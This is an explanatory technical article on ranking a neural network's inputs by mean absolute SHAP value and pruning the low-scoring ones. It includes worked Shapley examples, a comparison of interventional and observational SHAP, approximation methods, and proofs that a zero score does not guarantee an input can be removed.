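# Using SHAP rankings to prune the inputs of a trained neural network

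## What does it mean to prune a network's inputs by SHAP score?

A neural network for tabular data receives the same list of inputs for every example. A network that estimates a patient's risk of dementia might use age, blood pressure, years of schooling and hundreds of other columns from a medical database. Feature selection means choosing a shorter list that still predicts well. Many people now do this with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a single prediction into positive and negative shares, one for each input. Averaging the absolute values of an input's shares over many examples gives its score, and the inputs with the lowest scores become candidates for removal.

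Pruning a network's inputs means deleting columns from the data the network receives, and the inner layers can stay unchanged. In machine learning, "pruning" more often refers to deleting weights or neurons inside a network.

### The procedure

The usual form has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the available inputs.
2. Pick a sample of examples and compute a SHAP value for every input on every one of them. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, this gives a table of 100,000 signed numbers in the units of the network's output.
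3. Strip the signs and average each column of the table. The result is the input's mean absolute SHAP.
4. Rank the inputs by this score.
5. Drop the lowest, either by keeping a set number from the top or by keeping every input above a threshold.
6. Decide what to do with the network. One option is masking: keep the network unchanged and feed it a fixed or random value in place of each dropped input. The other is retraining, which means training again on the inputs that remain.

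Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, describe the simplest general version as choosing an objective, computing the Shapley values, and keeping the top *k* features. This procedure doesn't specify whether to mask the other inputs or retrain the network without them.

In *TransNRank*, An, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer, a neural network that uses an operation called attention to compare elements of its input in pairs, to predict which mutated protein fragments from a patient's tumour will provoke an immune response. Each fragment had 31 inputs, such as how strongly it binds to the molecules that display it to immune cells. They ranked the inputs by SHAP, kept the top 15 and retrained. They then removed the lowest-ranked input one at a time, training 30 networks for each set that remained. They also ranked the inputs by the size of the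 weights in the network's input layer. The two rankings agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.29), so the choice of score strongly affected which inputs would be removed.

### Where the method came from and who uses it

SHAP scores are based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. The rule applies to cooperative games, in which players form groups and each group earns a payoff, and it credits each player with part of the total. Statisticians later used it to divide the explanatory power of a linear regression among its variables.

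Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain a model's predictions, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing explanation methods all have the same form, a baseline plus one share per input. They proved that, within that family, only the Shapley value combines three properties: the baseline and shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs, so they also offered faster approximations, including Deep SHAP for neural networks.

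SHAP explains one prediction at a time. The practice of averaging its scores over many examples came later, and the software encourages it. The tutorial *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* analyses a bank's marketing calls to 45,211 clients. Its overview plot, made with the standard Python library, lists the inputs in descending order of mean absolute SHAP. Anyone who draws that plot gets a ranking of the inputs, even if they didn't intend to select features.

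In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg describe SHAP as by far the most widely used explanation method in science and list ten studies from 2022 to 2024 that rely on the averaged score. Bernard and colleagues used it to pick 20 of 48 clinical measurements that predict physiological age. Wang and colleagues used it to choose 4 of 32 variables from wastewater treatment plants for closer study. Rane and colleagues, predicting alcohol misuse from brain images, counted an input as significant if its score was at least twice the average. Qiu and colleagues applied the score to a deep learning system that distinguishes the causes of dementia and focused on the top 15 inputs.

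These studies mostly interpret the highest-ranked inputs and don't remove the lowest-ranked ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe removing low-scoring inputs as common practice, but they remark of their own list that scientists often mention feature selection and are careful about actually doing it. Fryer and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2021 and found two articles that applied the full method of ranking inputs and keeping the top ones, and four that suggested a variant of it.

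Some newer papers do clearly remove inputs. *ITU-DESC* (2026) describes a dementia risk score for participants in the UK Biobank health study, and its selection process started with 7,977 candidate inputs. The first step removed every input whose mean absolute SHAP value was zero in all five folds, which are the parts into which researchers split the data for repeated training and testing. This is the most cautious cut possible. A second method then selected from the remaining inputs.

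### The Shapley value

Suppose the players of a game enter a room one by one, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the group's payoff. This amount depends on who is already there. In an example from *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022), player 1 earns 7 alone, players 2 and 3 earn 23 together, and all three earn 25, so player 1 adds 7 by arriving first but only 2 by arriving last. The Shapley value removes this dependence on order by averaging each player's amount over all possible orders. Player 1's average over the six possible orders is 32/6, or about 5.3.

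For a set *F* of *d* players, with *v(S)* as the payoff of a group *S*, the value of player *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is what player *i* adds to the group *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. The members of *S* can arrive in |*S*|! orders, the players after *i* in (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! orders, and all *d* players in *d*! orders.

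Only this formula satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency requires the players' values to add up to the payoff of the full group. The null player axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any group. Symmetry gives equal values to two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. Additivity requires a player's value in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's values in each. Shapley's original list had three axioms because it combined efficiency and the null player axiom into one (Sobolev, *Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

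The null player axiom matters most for pruning. It guarantees that a player who never adds anything gets a value of zero, but a player can also get zero because its gains in some groups cancel its losses in others.

SHAP treats the inputs as the players in a game and one prediction as the payoff. It also needs a value function, which is a rule for the network's output when only some inputs are available. The common choice is to hold the available inputs at their actual values, fill in the others from the data many times, and average the outputs. With no inputs available, this gives the network's average prediction, called the base value. The SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the base value.

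### A worked example

A network of a single unit is small enough to do by hand. Let it compute

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

where ReLU is the common operation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let both inputs be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the base value is 1/4. Versions of SHAP differ in whether the filled-in values take account of the known ones, but the two inputs here are independent, and the versions agree.

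For the input (1,1), the prediction is 1. If *x*₁ is revealed first, the expected output rises from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4, because *x*₂ is 1 half of the time. If *x*₁ is revealed second, the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. The average of the two gains is 3/8. By symmetry *x*₂ also gets 3/8, and together they add up to the 3/4 difference between the base value and the prediction.

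At (1,0), the prediction is 0. *x*₁ again adds 1/4 to the expected output if it comes first, but adds nothing if it comes second, because *x*₂ = 0 already makes the output 0. Its SHAP value is therefore 1/8. *x*₂ lowers the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and by 1/2 if it comes second, which averages to −3/8. The two values sum to −1/4, which is the prediction minus the average output. The other two rows are computed the same way.

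| Example (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Output | SHAP value of *x*₁ | SHAP value of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| (0,1) | 0 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| (0,0) | 0 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| Mean of signed values | | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The signed values average to zero for both inputs even though the output depends on both, so the procedure takes absolute values before averaging. The mean absolute score is 1/4 for each input, so they tie and the ranking gives no reason to drop either. A third input with a weight of zero would score 0 on every example and leave the other scores unchanged. It would rank last, and removing it would not change the output. Pruning by SHAP score relies on the hope that low-scoring inputs in a large network can likewise be removed with little effect.

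### Why people prune inputs

The most concrete reason to prune is that input data can be laborious or slow to collect. An and colleagues prune because extracting many features for each protein fragment is laborious. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a radio system where the gain is easier to measure. A base station sends out a series of wide beams, the phone reports how strongly it receives each one, and a network predicts the best narrow beam. Each input measurement takes transmission time. Khan and colleagues ranked the wide beams with Deep SHAP, removed the least important and trained on the rest. This shortened the beam sweep by at least 62%, with accuracy comparable to that of networks with all the inputs.

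Some people prune inputs hoping to improve predictions. An input unrelated to the outcome still has weights, and training can use them to fit coincidences in the sample, especially when there are few examples. An and colleagues had only 82 immune-provoking fragments to train on, and found that networks with fewer layers did better on so little data. Removing inputs also makes coincidences harder to fit, but the inputs with the lowest SHAP scores aren't necessarily the noisy ones. If the network has already fitted the noise in an input, that input affects its predictions, and its SHAP score reflects that effect.

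A shorter list is also easier to read and check, which many scientists want from a model. Fryer and colleagues warn that such aims usually conflict, because the inputs that best describe a process may not be the ones that predict best or cost least, so a threshold that suits one aim can be wrong for another.

Pruning inputs often saves less computation than people expect. Consider a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 units and one output. Of its 576,000 weights, 51,200 connect the inputs to the first hidden layer, 524,288 connect the hidden layers to each other, and 512 lead to the output. Removing half of the inputs deletes 25,600 weights, about 4% of the total. Nearly all the computation happens between the hidden layers, where the number of inputs has no effect.

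How much a cut saves depends on the shape of the network. With only one hidden layer of 512 units, the same cut would delete almost half of the weights. The saving in attention is larger still if the network treats each input as a separate element, because attention scores every pair of elements. Going from 100 inputs to 50 reduces the scores per attention operation from 10,000 to 2,500. *Low Complexity Neural Network Digital Predistortion of Wideband Power Amplifiers* (2026) studies networks that correct the distortion of radio amplifiers, and reports that the number of inputs directly controls the trade-off between complexity and performance, with the best range being 100 to 200. Its ranking method, which is not SHAP, rewards an input for the information it shares with the output and penalises overlap with inputs already on the list.

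Pruning can also save computation before the final network exists. *ITU-DESC* used SHAP scores to shorten the list of inputs before applying a wrapper method, which trains many models on different sets of inputs and compares them.

### Three claims that a low rank may seem to support

"This input is unimportant" can mean at least three different things, and people often slide from one to another. Each needs its own evidence.

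**The trained network does not use the input.** Changing the input while holding the others fixed never changes the output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define an input as removable over a set of points if any two points in the set that agree on all other inputs produce the same output. Suppose one column always duplicates another and the network uses only the original. Over real data, the original is removable by this definition because the duplicate determines the output just as well. To test whether the network uses an input, the set must therefore include combinations that never occur in the data, where the two columns differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that a mean SHAP score of zero over real data does not guarantee that an input is removable even over that data.

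**The network can lose the input without retraining.** The test is the network's accuracy on new examples after the input is masked. A network can pass even if it uses the input. For instance, if it learned a coincidental pattern in its training data from that input, masking changes many outputs but leaves overall accuracy the same or even improves it.

**A retrained network does not need the input** if a new network, trained only on the remaining inputs, predicts as well as the old one did. For example, a network that receives temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit may rely on each for half of the signal, so masking one would make its predictions worse. After retraining, either column alone is enough. Such an input is redundant, meaning that it adds no predictive information once the others are known.

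Evidence that a network does not use an input also supports the weaker claims. If the output never depends on the input, masking it is harmless. Masking replaces the input with a fixed value, and the next layer can absorb that value times its weights as a constant. The masked network is therefore equivalent to a network without that input, so retraining on the shorter list only has to find a network that performs as well. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones, as the two temperature columns show.

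A SHAP calculation bears most directly on how a trained network uses its inputs, because it compares that one network's outputs with each other and ignores the true answers. Measuring how much an input is needed would require a Shapley value for a different game, which Rozemberczki and colleagues call the feature selection game. In that game, the payoff of a group of inputs is the performance of a model trained on that group alone. Computing the value exactly for the 31 inputs used by An and colleagues would require training more than two billion networks. Lundberg and Lee describe an early method of this type, which retrained a linear regression for every subset of inputs, and they note that filling in missing inputs from the data removes the need to retrain. This substitution makes SHAP faster, but it also means that SHAP doesn't directly measure how well a network retrained on fewer inputs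 would perform.

Researchers who prune inputs usually test whether the network needs the ones they removed. An and colleagues retrained after every removal, and Khan and colleagues trained again on the shorter list of beams, so their accuracy figures measure how well a network does without the removed inputs. *Decoratypes* (2025), a study of machine learning for discovering new materials, makes a larger inference from SHAP rankings. It selects the top 20 inputs using SHAP values from two kinds of decision-tree model, then feeds them to four kinds of model, two of which had no part in the ranking. For those two, a low rank shows only that a different model made little use of the input.

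## How is a SHAP score computed for a neural network?

The Shapley formula needs a value for every subset of the inputs, but a trained network accepts only complete examples. Computing SHAP scores therefore requires choosing what to feed the network in place of the inputs missing from a subset, how to avoid running it on every subset, and which examples and outputs to score. Each choice can change the ranking used for pruning.

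### Interventional and observational SHAP

Let *x* be the example to explain, *S* the set of known inputs, and *X* a random example from the data. Interventional SHAP keeps the known inputs at their values in *x* and draws the remaining inputs, written *S̄*, from their overall distribution:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Observational SHAP draws the remaining inputs only from examples that match the known values:

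$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose the known input is an age of 80 and an unknown input is years since retirement. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, combines the age of 80 with retirement values from all patients, including 25-year-olds who have never retired. Observational SHAP, also called conditional SHAP, uses only retirement values that occur among 80-year-olds. The two versions give the same scores when the inputs are independent, as in the previous section's worked example.

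*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-input example in which interventional and observational SHAP disagree. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always have the same value. The model outputs *x*₁, so its average output is 1/2, and its output for the example (1,1) is 1. Under interventional SHAP, fixing *x*₂ at 1 leaves the expected output at 1/2, so *x*₂ gets 0 and *x*₁ gets the full difference of 1/2. Under observational SHAP, learning that *x*₂ = 1 also reveals that *x*₁ = 1. This raises the expected output by 1/2 if *x*₂ comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so each input gets 1/4.

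Two other models that give the same outputs on this data make the difference clearer. The table shows the mean absolute SHAP score of each input.

| Model | Interventional (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Observational (*x*₁, *x*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Observational SHAP gives the three models the same scores because it runs them only on examples that can occur, where their outputs agree. Interventional SHAP also runs them on (0,1) and (1,0), where their outputs differ. Those two inputs never appear in the training data, so the data can't determine which of the three functions a network will learn.

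Imperfect correlation has a milder effect. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated three normally distributed inputs with means of zero and explained the output of the model *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ at (1,1,1). Interventional SHAP gives the inputs values of 1, 2 and 3, however strongly they correlate. If *x*₂ and *x*₃ have a correlation of ρ, their observational SHAP values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. With a correlation of 0.9, these are 2.45 and 2.55, so the two inputs nearly tie.

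### True to the model or true to the data?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational value function. Because this is hard to compute, they assumed that the inputs were independent and used the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version should have been the definition. They want to measure how the network's output responds when someone sets its inputs directly, so relations between the real quantities that the inputs represent don't matter. They therefore warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the observational version, because that version can give credit to an input that the network does not use.

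In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) defend the observational version, which fills in the unknown inputs from their distribution given the known ones. They argue that only this approach is consistent with the axioms of probability, and that it lets the scores measure the information that inputs carry.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the purpose. They describe interventional SHAP as "true to the model" and observational SHAP as "true to the data". They illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gives body mass index a score of zero, while observational SHAP gives it a substantial share of the attribution because it correlates with the inputs.

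They then tested each version on a task that they thought suited it. For the interventional version, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's inputs by each version's SHAP values and set up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because an input's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, and setting the input to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that amount.

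The second test is more relevant to feature selection. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and give the others zero weight. When they ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional ranking at each position in the list. However, interventional SHAP did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the observational calculation took six hours. All of these models were linear, so the experiments don't show how the two versions would compare on a neural network.

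*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between observational and interventional SHAP a catch-22. Observational SHAP needs a model of how the inputs relate to each other, and its scores change if someone adds a copy of an input, even when the predictions stay the same. Interventional SHAP runs the network on impossible examples. For instance, if a third input is always the product of the first two, filling it in separately almost always breaks that rule. The network never trained on such examples, so its outputs on them are weak evidence of what it learned from real ones. Others have exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real data but behave fairly on the artificial examples, so the SHAP values don't reveal the discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches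 to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the link between a model and a Shapley game as controversial.

The better version of SHAP for pruning depends on whether the network will be retrained. If the trained network is kept, interventional SHAP is the closer match because, like masking, it replaces a column's values without regard to the other columns. Observational SHAP accounts for dependence between inputs, which matters more for retraining, but it splits the credit between two copies of an input without marking either as redundant.

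In practice, this choice usually depends on the software. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, classify both common methods for neural networks, KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP, as interventional. Computing observational values takes an extra step, such as training a second network to generate plausible values for the unknown inputs or to reproduce the original network's outputs when some inputs are missing. Researchers who quote Lundberg and Lee's definition and run the standard code therefore define observational values but compute interventional ones.

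### KernelSHAP

The software estimates the interventional value function with background data, a set of examples that supply values for the unknown inputs. It runs the network once for each pairing of an input subset with a background example. With the 31 inputs that An and colleagues used and 100 background examples, an exact calculation would take about 215 billion runs to explain one prediction.

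KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling subsets and fitting a linear regression. Each subset becomes a row of zeros and ones that marks which inputs are known, and the regression predicts *v(S)* from that row. Its coefficients are the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee proved that this works if a subset *S* of the *d* inputs has the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With ten inputs, a subset of one has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five has a weight of 1/700. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight because they come closest to isolating the effect of a single input. The formula gives the empty and full subsets infinite weight, so the regression must match them exactly.

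For the network ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) from the previous section, the regression gives the exact SHAP scores at (1,1). The base value is 1/4 and the output is 1, so the two coefficients must add up to 3/4. Knowing either input alone gives an expected output of 1/2, which is 1/4 above the base value, so without the sum constraint each coefficient would be 1/4. The closest fit that adds up to 3/4 is 3/8 each.

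KernelSHAP treats the network as a black box. If it evaluates every subset of inputs, its values are exact for the chosen background data. If it samples subsets, the estimates vary from run to run, although Chen, Covert and colleagues describe them as unbiased or nearly so. This variation can distort the bottom of a ranking. An unused input's errors can be positive or negative, but mean absolute SHAP removes the signs before averaging, so the errors don't cancel and the input gets a positive score. Lundberg and Lee found that penalising the regression coefficients made the estimates more efficient, but a Lasso penalty also sets small coefficients to exactly zero, so an input that the network uses may get a value of zero.

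Sampling is unnecessary when a network has few enough inputs to evaluate every subset. Thomas, Battaglia and colleagues (2024), in *SpectroTranslator*, trained a neural network to convert measurements of stars from one sky survey to the scale of another. The main network had six inputs: four properties of the star and two colours. To explain 100 stars, they ran KernelSHAP with 100 background stars and 100 permutations, which they count as a million computations. Six inputs have only 64 subsets, so an exact calculation with the same stars would have taken 640,000 runs of the network.

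### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP gains speed by using the network's layers. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activity on the example with its activity on a reference input. Both inputs go through the network, and the method records the value at every unit. It then computes a multiplier for each step, which is the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU whose input changes from *a*′ to *a*, it is

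$$m=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a')}{a-a'}.$$

The method multiplies these numbers along each path from the output back to an input, then adds the products over all the paths to get the input's total multiplier. The input's share is this total times the difference between its value and its reference value. One backward pass gives the shares of all the inputs.

Lundberg and Lee's original version of Deep SHAP used the average input as its only reference. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that SHAP values for a background distribution are the average of the values for each single reference. Deep SHAP should therefore repeat the calculation for each background example and average the shares. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), Chen, Lundberg and Lee used this version and found it about ten times faster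 than methods that treat the network as a black box.

Deep SHAP's shares always add up to the correct total, but the individual shares can still be wrong. Take the same one-unit network at (1,0), with (0,1) as the reference. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 is 0 at both points, so the output is also 0 at both, and Deep SHAP gives both inputs zero. The exact calculation changes one input at a time and averages over both orders. If *x*₁ changes first, the network passes through (1,1), where the output is 1, so the exact shares for this reference are 1/2 and −1/2. Averaged over all four possible references, Deep SHAP gives 0 and −1/4 at this example, whereas the exact values are 1/8 and −3/8. Over the whole data set, each input's mean absolute score is 3/16 with Deep SHAP and 1/4 with the exact calculation.

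Both inputs lose the same amount in this symmetrical network, so their order doesn't change. In a larger network, inputs whose effects depend on combinations could lose more than others. Lundberg and Lee derived the shortcut by assuming that the inputs are independent and the network is linear, but a network isn't linear where such combinations matter. Chen, Covert and colleagues therefore classify Deep SHAP as biased but free of sampling noise. Rerunning it on the same background data gives the same ranking, even if that ranking is wrong.

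### Gradient-based SHAP

A third group of methods uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient at the example itself can mislead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the function 1 − *e*^(−5*x*) at *x* = 1. Moving *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but by *x* = 1 the curve has flattened and the gradient is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference *x*′ to the example:

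$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

GradientSHAP, also called Expected Gradients, averages this quantity over many background examples. It requires a differentiable network and one gradient evaluation for each step along the line, for each background example.

Integrated Gradients generally gives a different result from the Shapley value because it moves all the inputs together along the line, whereas the Shapley formula switches them one at a time. For the function *x*₁*x*₂² with a reference of (0,0), the output at (1,1) is 1 and appears only when both inputs are present, so each input's Shapley value is 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives *x*₁ one third and *x*₂ two thirds, because the square makes the output more sensitive to *x*₂ along the line. It therefore ranks *x*₂ first, even though the two Shapley values are equal.

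Such differences are common among explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. That comparison included methods other than SHAP and used rankings for single predictions, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement between averaged SHAP rankings. Sarpong and Commey add that methods with different references or value functions compute different quantities, so no one should expect them to agree. They suggest matching those settings before checking each method against an estimate that uses more computation.

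### Background data

SHAP scores depend on the background data that the network's prediction is compared with. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed this with an MLP that used US health survey data to predict death within fifteen years. They used Deep SHAP to explain its prediction for a 74-year-old man against two backgrounds. With the whole population as background, age and sex had large SHAP scores. With older men as background, the effect of sex disappeared, the effect of age shrank, and physical activity became much more important. When they repeated the comparison for many older men, the order of the remaining inputs changed too. Someone who pruned by the second ranking would have dropped sex, although the network uses it to distinguish men from women.

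A single reference makes the scores depend heavily on arbitrary values. In Deep SHAP, an input that equals its reference value gets a score of zero, whatever its weight. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed this on an image classifier, where an all-black reference gave dark pixels very little credit. Using 1,000 random training images as the background instead removed most of that bias. The same problem occurs in tabular data. Chen, Covert and colleagues use all-zero reference values to explain a linear model's prediction for a man. The score for the sex column is 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if the same model codes men as 1.

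Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend choosing the examples at random for a large background set and by clustering for a small one, so that the small set covers the data better. A larger set reduces the effect of chance but takes more computation, because each added example requires another run of the network for every subset.

The choice of examples to explain also affects the ranking. Thomas and colleagues warn that their scores mostly describe metal-rich stars, the most common kind in their sample. Temperature, for example, contributes less to the network's conversion of metal content for metal-poor stars. An average over 100 random examples includes few cases from any rare group, so it can hide an input that matters mainly for that group.

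### The scale of the inputs

Thomas and colleagues standardised their data so that every column had an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They warn that a different scaler, such as one that maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1, can change the mean absolute SHAP values and the relative importance of the inputs.

The units of an input do not by themselves affect its SHAP values. Dividing a temperature column by 1,000 and multiplying its first-layer weights by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs and SHAP values unchanged. The choice of scaler matters because it changes training, so the network can learn a different function. It also matters when the reference is all zeros, because zero is a column's mean after standardisation but its minimum after min-max scaling.

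### The scale and number of the outputs

SHAP values have the units of the output being explained, so the choice of output can also change how the inputs rank. A classifier usually computes a logit, an unbounded score that a final step turns into a probability. Chen, Lundberg and Lee's method can explain the logit, the probability or the error of the prediction. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 only raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. An input that mainly makes confident predictions more confident can therefore rank high on the logit scale and low on the probability scale.

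A network with several outputs has a separate set of SHAP values for each output. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* applies Deep SHAP to a network that uses phone sensors to distinguish six activities, so each input has six scores. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that any rule that mixes the outputs breaks at least one of the Shapley axioms.

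Feature selection needs a single ranking, so the researcher must choose a rule for combining each input's scores across the outputs. Suppose input A scores 0.6 on one output and 0 on two others, while input B scores 0.25 on all three. B ranks higher by the sum, and A ranks higher by the maximum. The researcher must also take absolute values before adding the scores, because class probabilities always sum to 1, so an input's signed values across the classes sum to zero.

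When outputs have different units, summing SHAP values across them is also a problem, because a sum over temperature in kelvin and chemical abundance would mostly reflect temperature. Thomas and colleagues divided each input's mean absolute SHAP value by the total for that output and reported the percentages separately for each output. This makes the outputs comparable, but averaging the percentages would still assume that all outputs matter equally.

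### What a study must report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use such explanations. For a pruning study, someone who wants to reproduce the ranking needs at least the following:

- the trained network, its training data and the scaling of its inputs and outputs
- the output that the scores explain, including whether it is a logit or a probability, and any rule for combining several outputs
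- the value function that the software actually estimated
- the source and size of the background data, and how the researchers selected them
- the approximation method and software version, with the number of samples, the random seed and any regularisation
- the number and source of the explained examples
- the formula that turns their SHAP values into one score per input

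## Does a low score show that an input can go?

As mentioned in the first section, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a score of zero on real data doesn't make an input removable. Their proof uses a function of two inputs whose data all lie on a ring in the plane. The first input's interventional SHAP value is 0 at every point on the ring, so its mean absolute SHAP is also 0. A SHAP ranking would therefore put that input last, even though the output varies with it on the ring.

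They found the function by computer search, dividing the plane into a grid and giving the function one value per cell. SHAP values are weighted sums of these cell values, so a linear program could search for cell values that make the first input's SHAP value zero throughout the ring. Among those, it looked for the ones that gave the largest difference in output between two cells with the same second input.

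### A version with four data points

The same effect appears in an example small enough to do by hand. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ take the values −1, 0 and 1, and let only four combinations occur in the data, all equally often: (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). The function is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1-4x_2^2).$$

On all four real examples the output equals *x*₁. So *x*₁ alone predicts the output perfectly, and *x*₂ is unnecessary.

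At (1,0) the output is 1, and the average output over the data is 0. If *x*₁ is added first, SHAP fills in *x*₂ from the data, where it is 0 half of the time and ±1 the other half. The function gives 1 when *x*₂ is 0 and −3 when *x*₂ is ±1, so the expected output falls from 0 to −1. If *x*₂ is added first, the expected output stays at 0, and adding *x*₁ then raises it to 1. The SHAP value of *x*₁ is the average of these two changes, −1 and 1, which is 0. By symmetry, it is also 0 at (−1,0), and it is 0 at the other two points, where *x*₁ is 0.

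The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 0 for *x*₁ and 1/2 for *x*₂. Pruning the input with the lower score would remove the only one that matters. The function outputs −3 only at combinations, such as (1,1), that never occur in the data. Interventional SHAP still evaluates the function at these combinations, and the resulting outputs cancel the real effect of *x*₁.

### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose computing the scores on shuffled data. Before running SHAP, the researcher randomly reorders each column of the data table independently, so every column keeps its values but the rows mix values from different examples. The researcher then uses the shuffled rows both as the examples to explain and as the background data. The SHAP software needs no changes.

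In the four-point example, a quarter of the shuffled rows are corners such as (1,1), where the SHAP value of *x*₁ is 2 or −2. This raises the score of *x*₁ from 0 to 1/2, so *x*₁ no longer looks unused in the ranking.

Three theorems support this procedure:

- Theorem 6 covers scores of exactly zero. The function ignores an input over all combinations that shuffling can produce if, and only if, the input's SHAP value is 0 at every one of them.
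- Theorem 11 covers small scores. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are *d* inputs, and an input's mean absolute SHAP on shuffled data is at most ε. Then some function that doesn't use the input differs from the original by a mean squared error of less than *d*²ε, averaged over shuffled data.
- Theorem 12 gives a similar bound for KernelSHAP, the sampling method that most people run. The bound becomes *d*²(ε + η), where η is the gap between KernelSHAP's result on a finite sample and its result on unlimited data. It holds even if KernelSHAP is a poor approximation of the true SHAP values.

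The proof starts by writing an input's SHAP value as *A* − *B*. *A* is a weighted average of the expected outputs for all subsets that include the input, and *B* is the corresponding average for the subsets without it. *B* doesn't depend on the input's value because its calculation never uses that value. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, then *A* equals *B*, so *A* doesn't depend on the input's value either.

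One of the terms in *A* is the network's output with all inputs known, which has a weight of 1/*d*. Most of the proof shows that the other terms can't cancel it, so if *A* ignores the input, the network must as well. When the SHAP values are small instead of zero, *A* almost ignores the input. Working back from *A* to the network can magnify the remaining dependence by a factor of at most *d*, or *d*² for squared errors. The argument fails if it uses only real rows, because *A* and *B* may be equal there and differ elsewhere, as they do in the four-point example.

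### How low the score has to be

Theorem 11 gives a useful bound only when the scores are very small. Two outputs between 0 and 1 can't have a squared difference above 1, so the bound is uninformative unless *d*²ε is less than 1. With 20 inputs, ε must be below 0.0025. A model that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, and the bound improves on that only if ε is below 0.000625. To guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1, or ten percentage points on a predicted probability, ε must be at most 0.000025.

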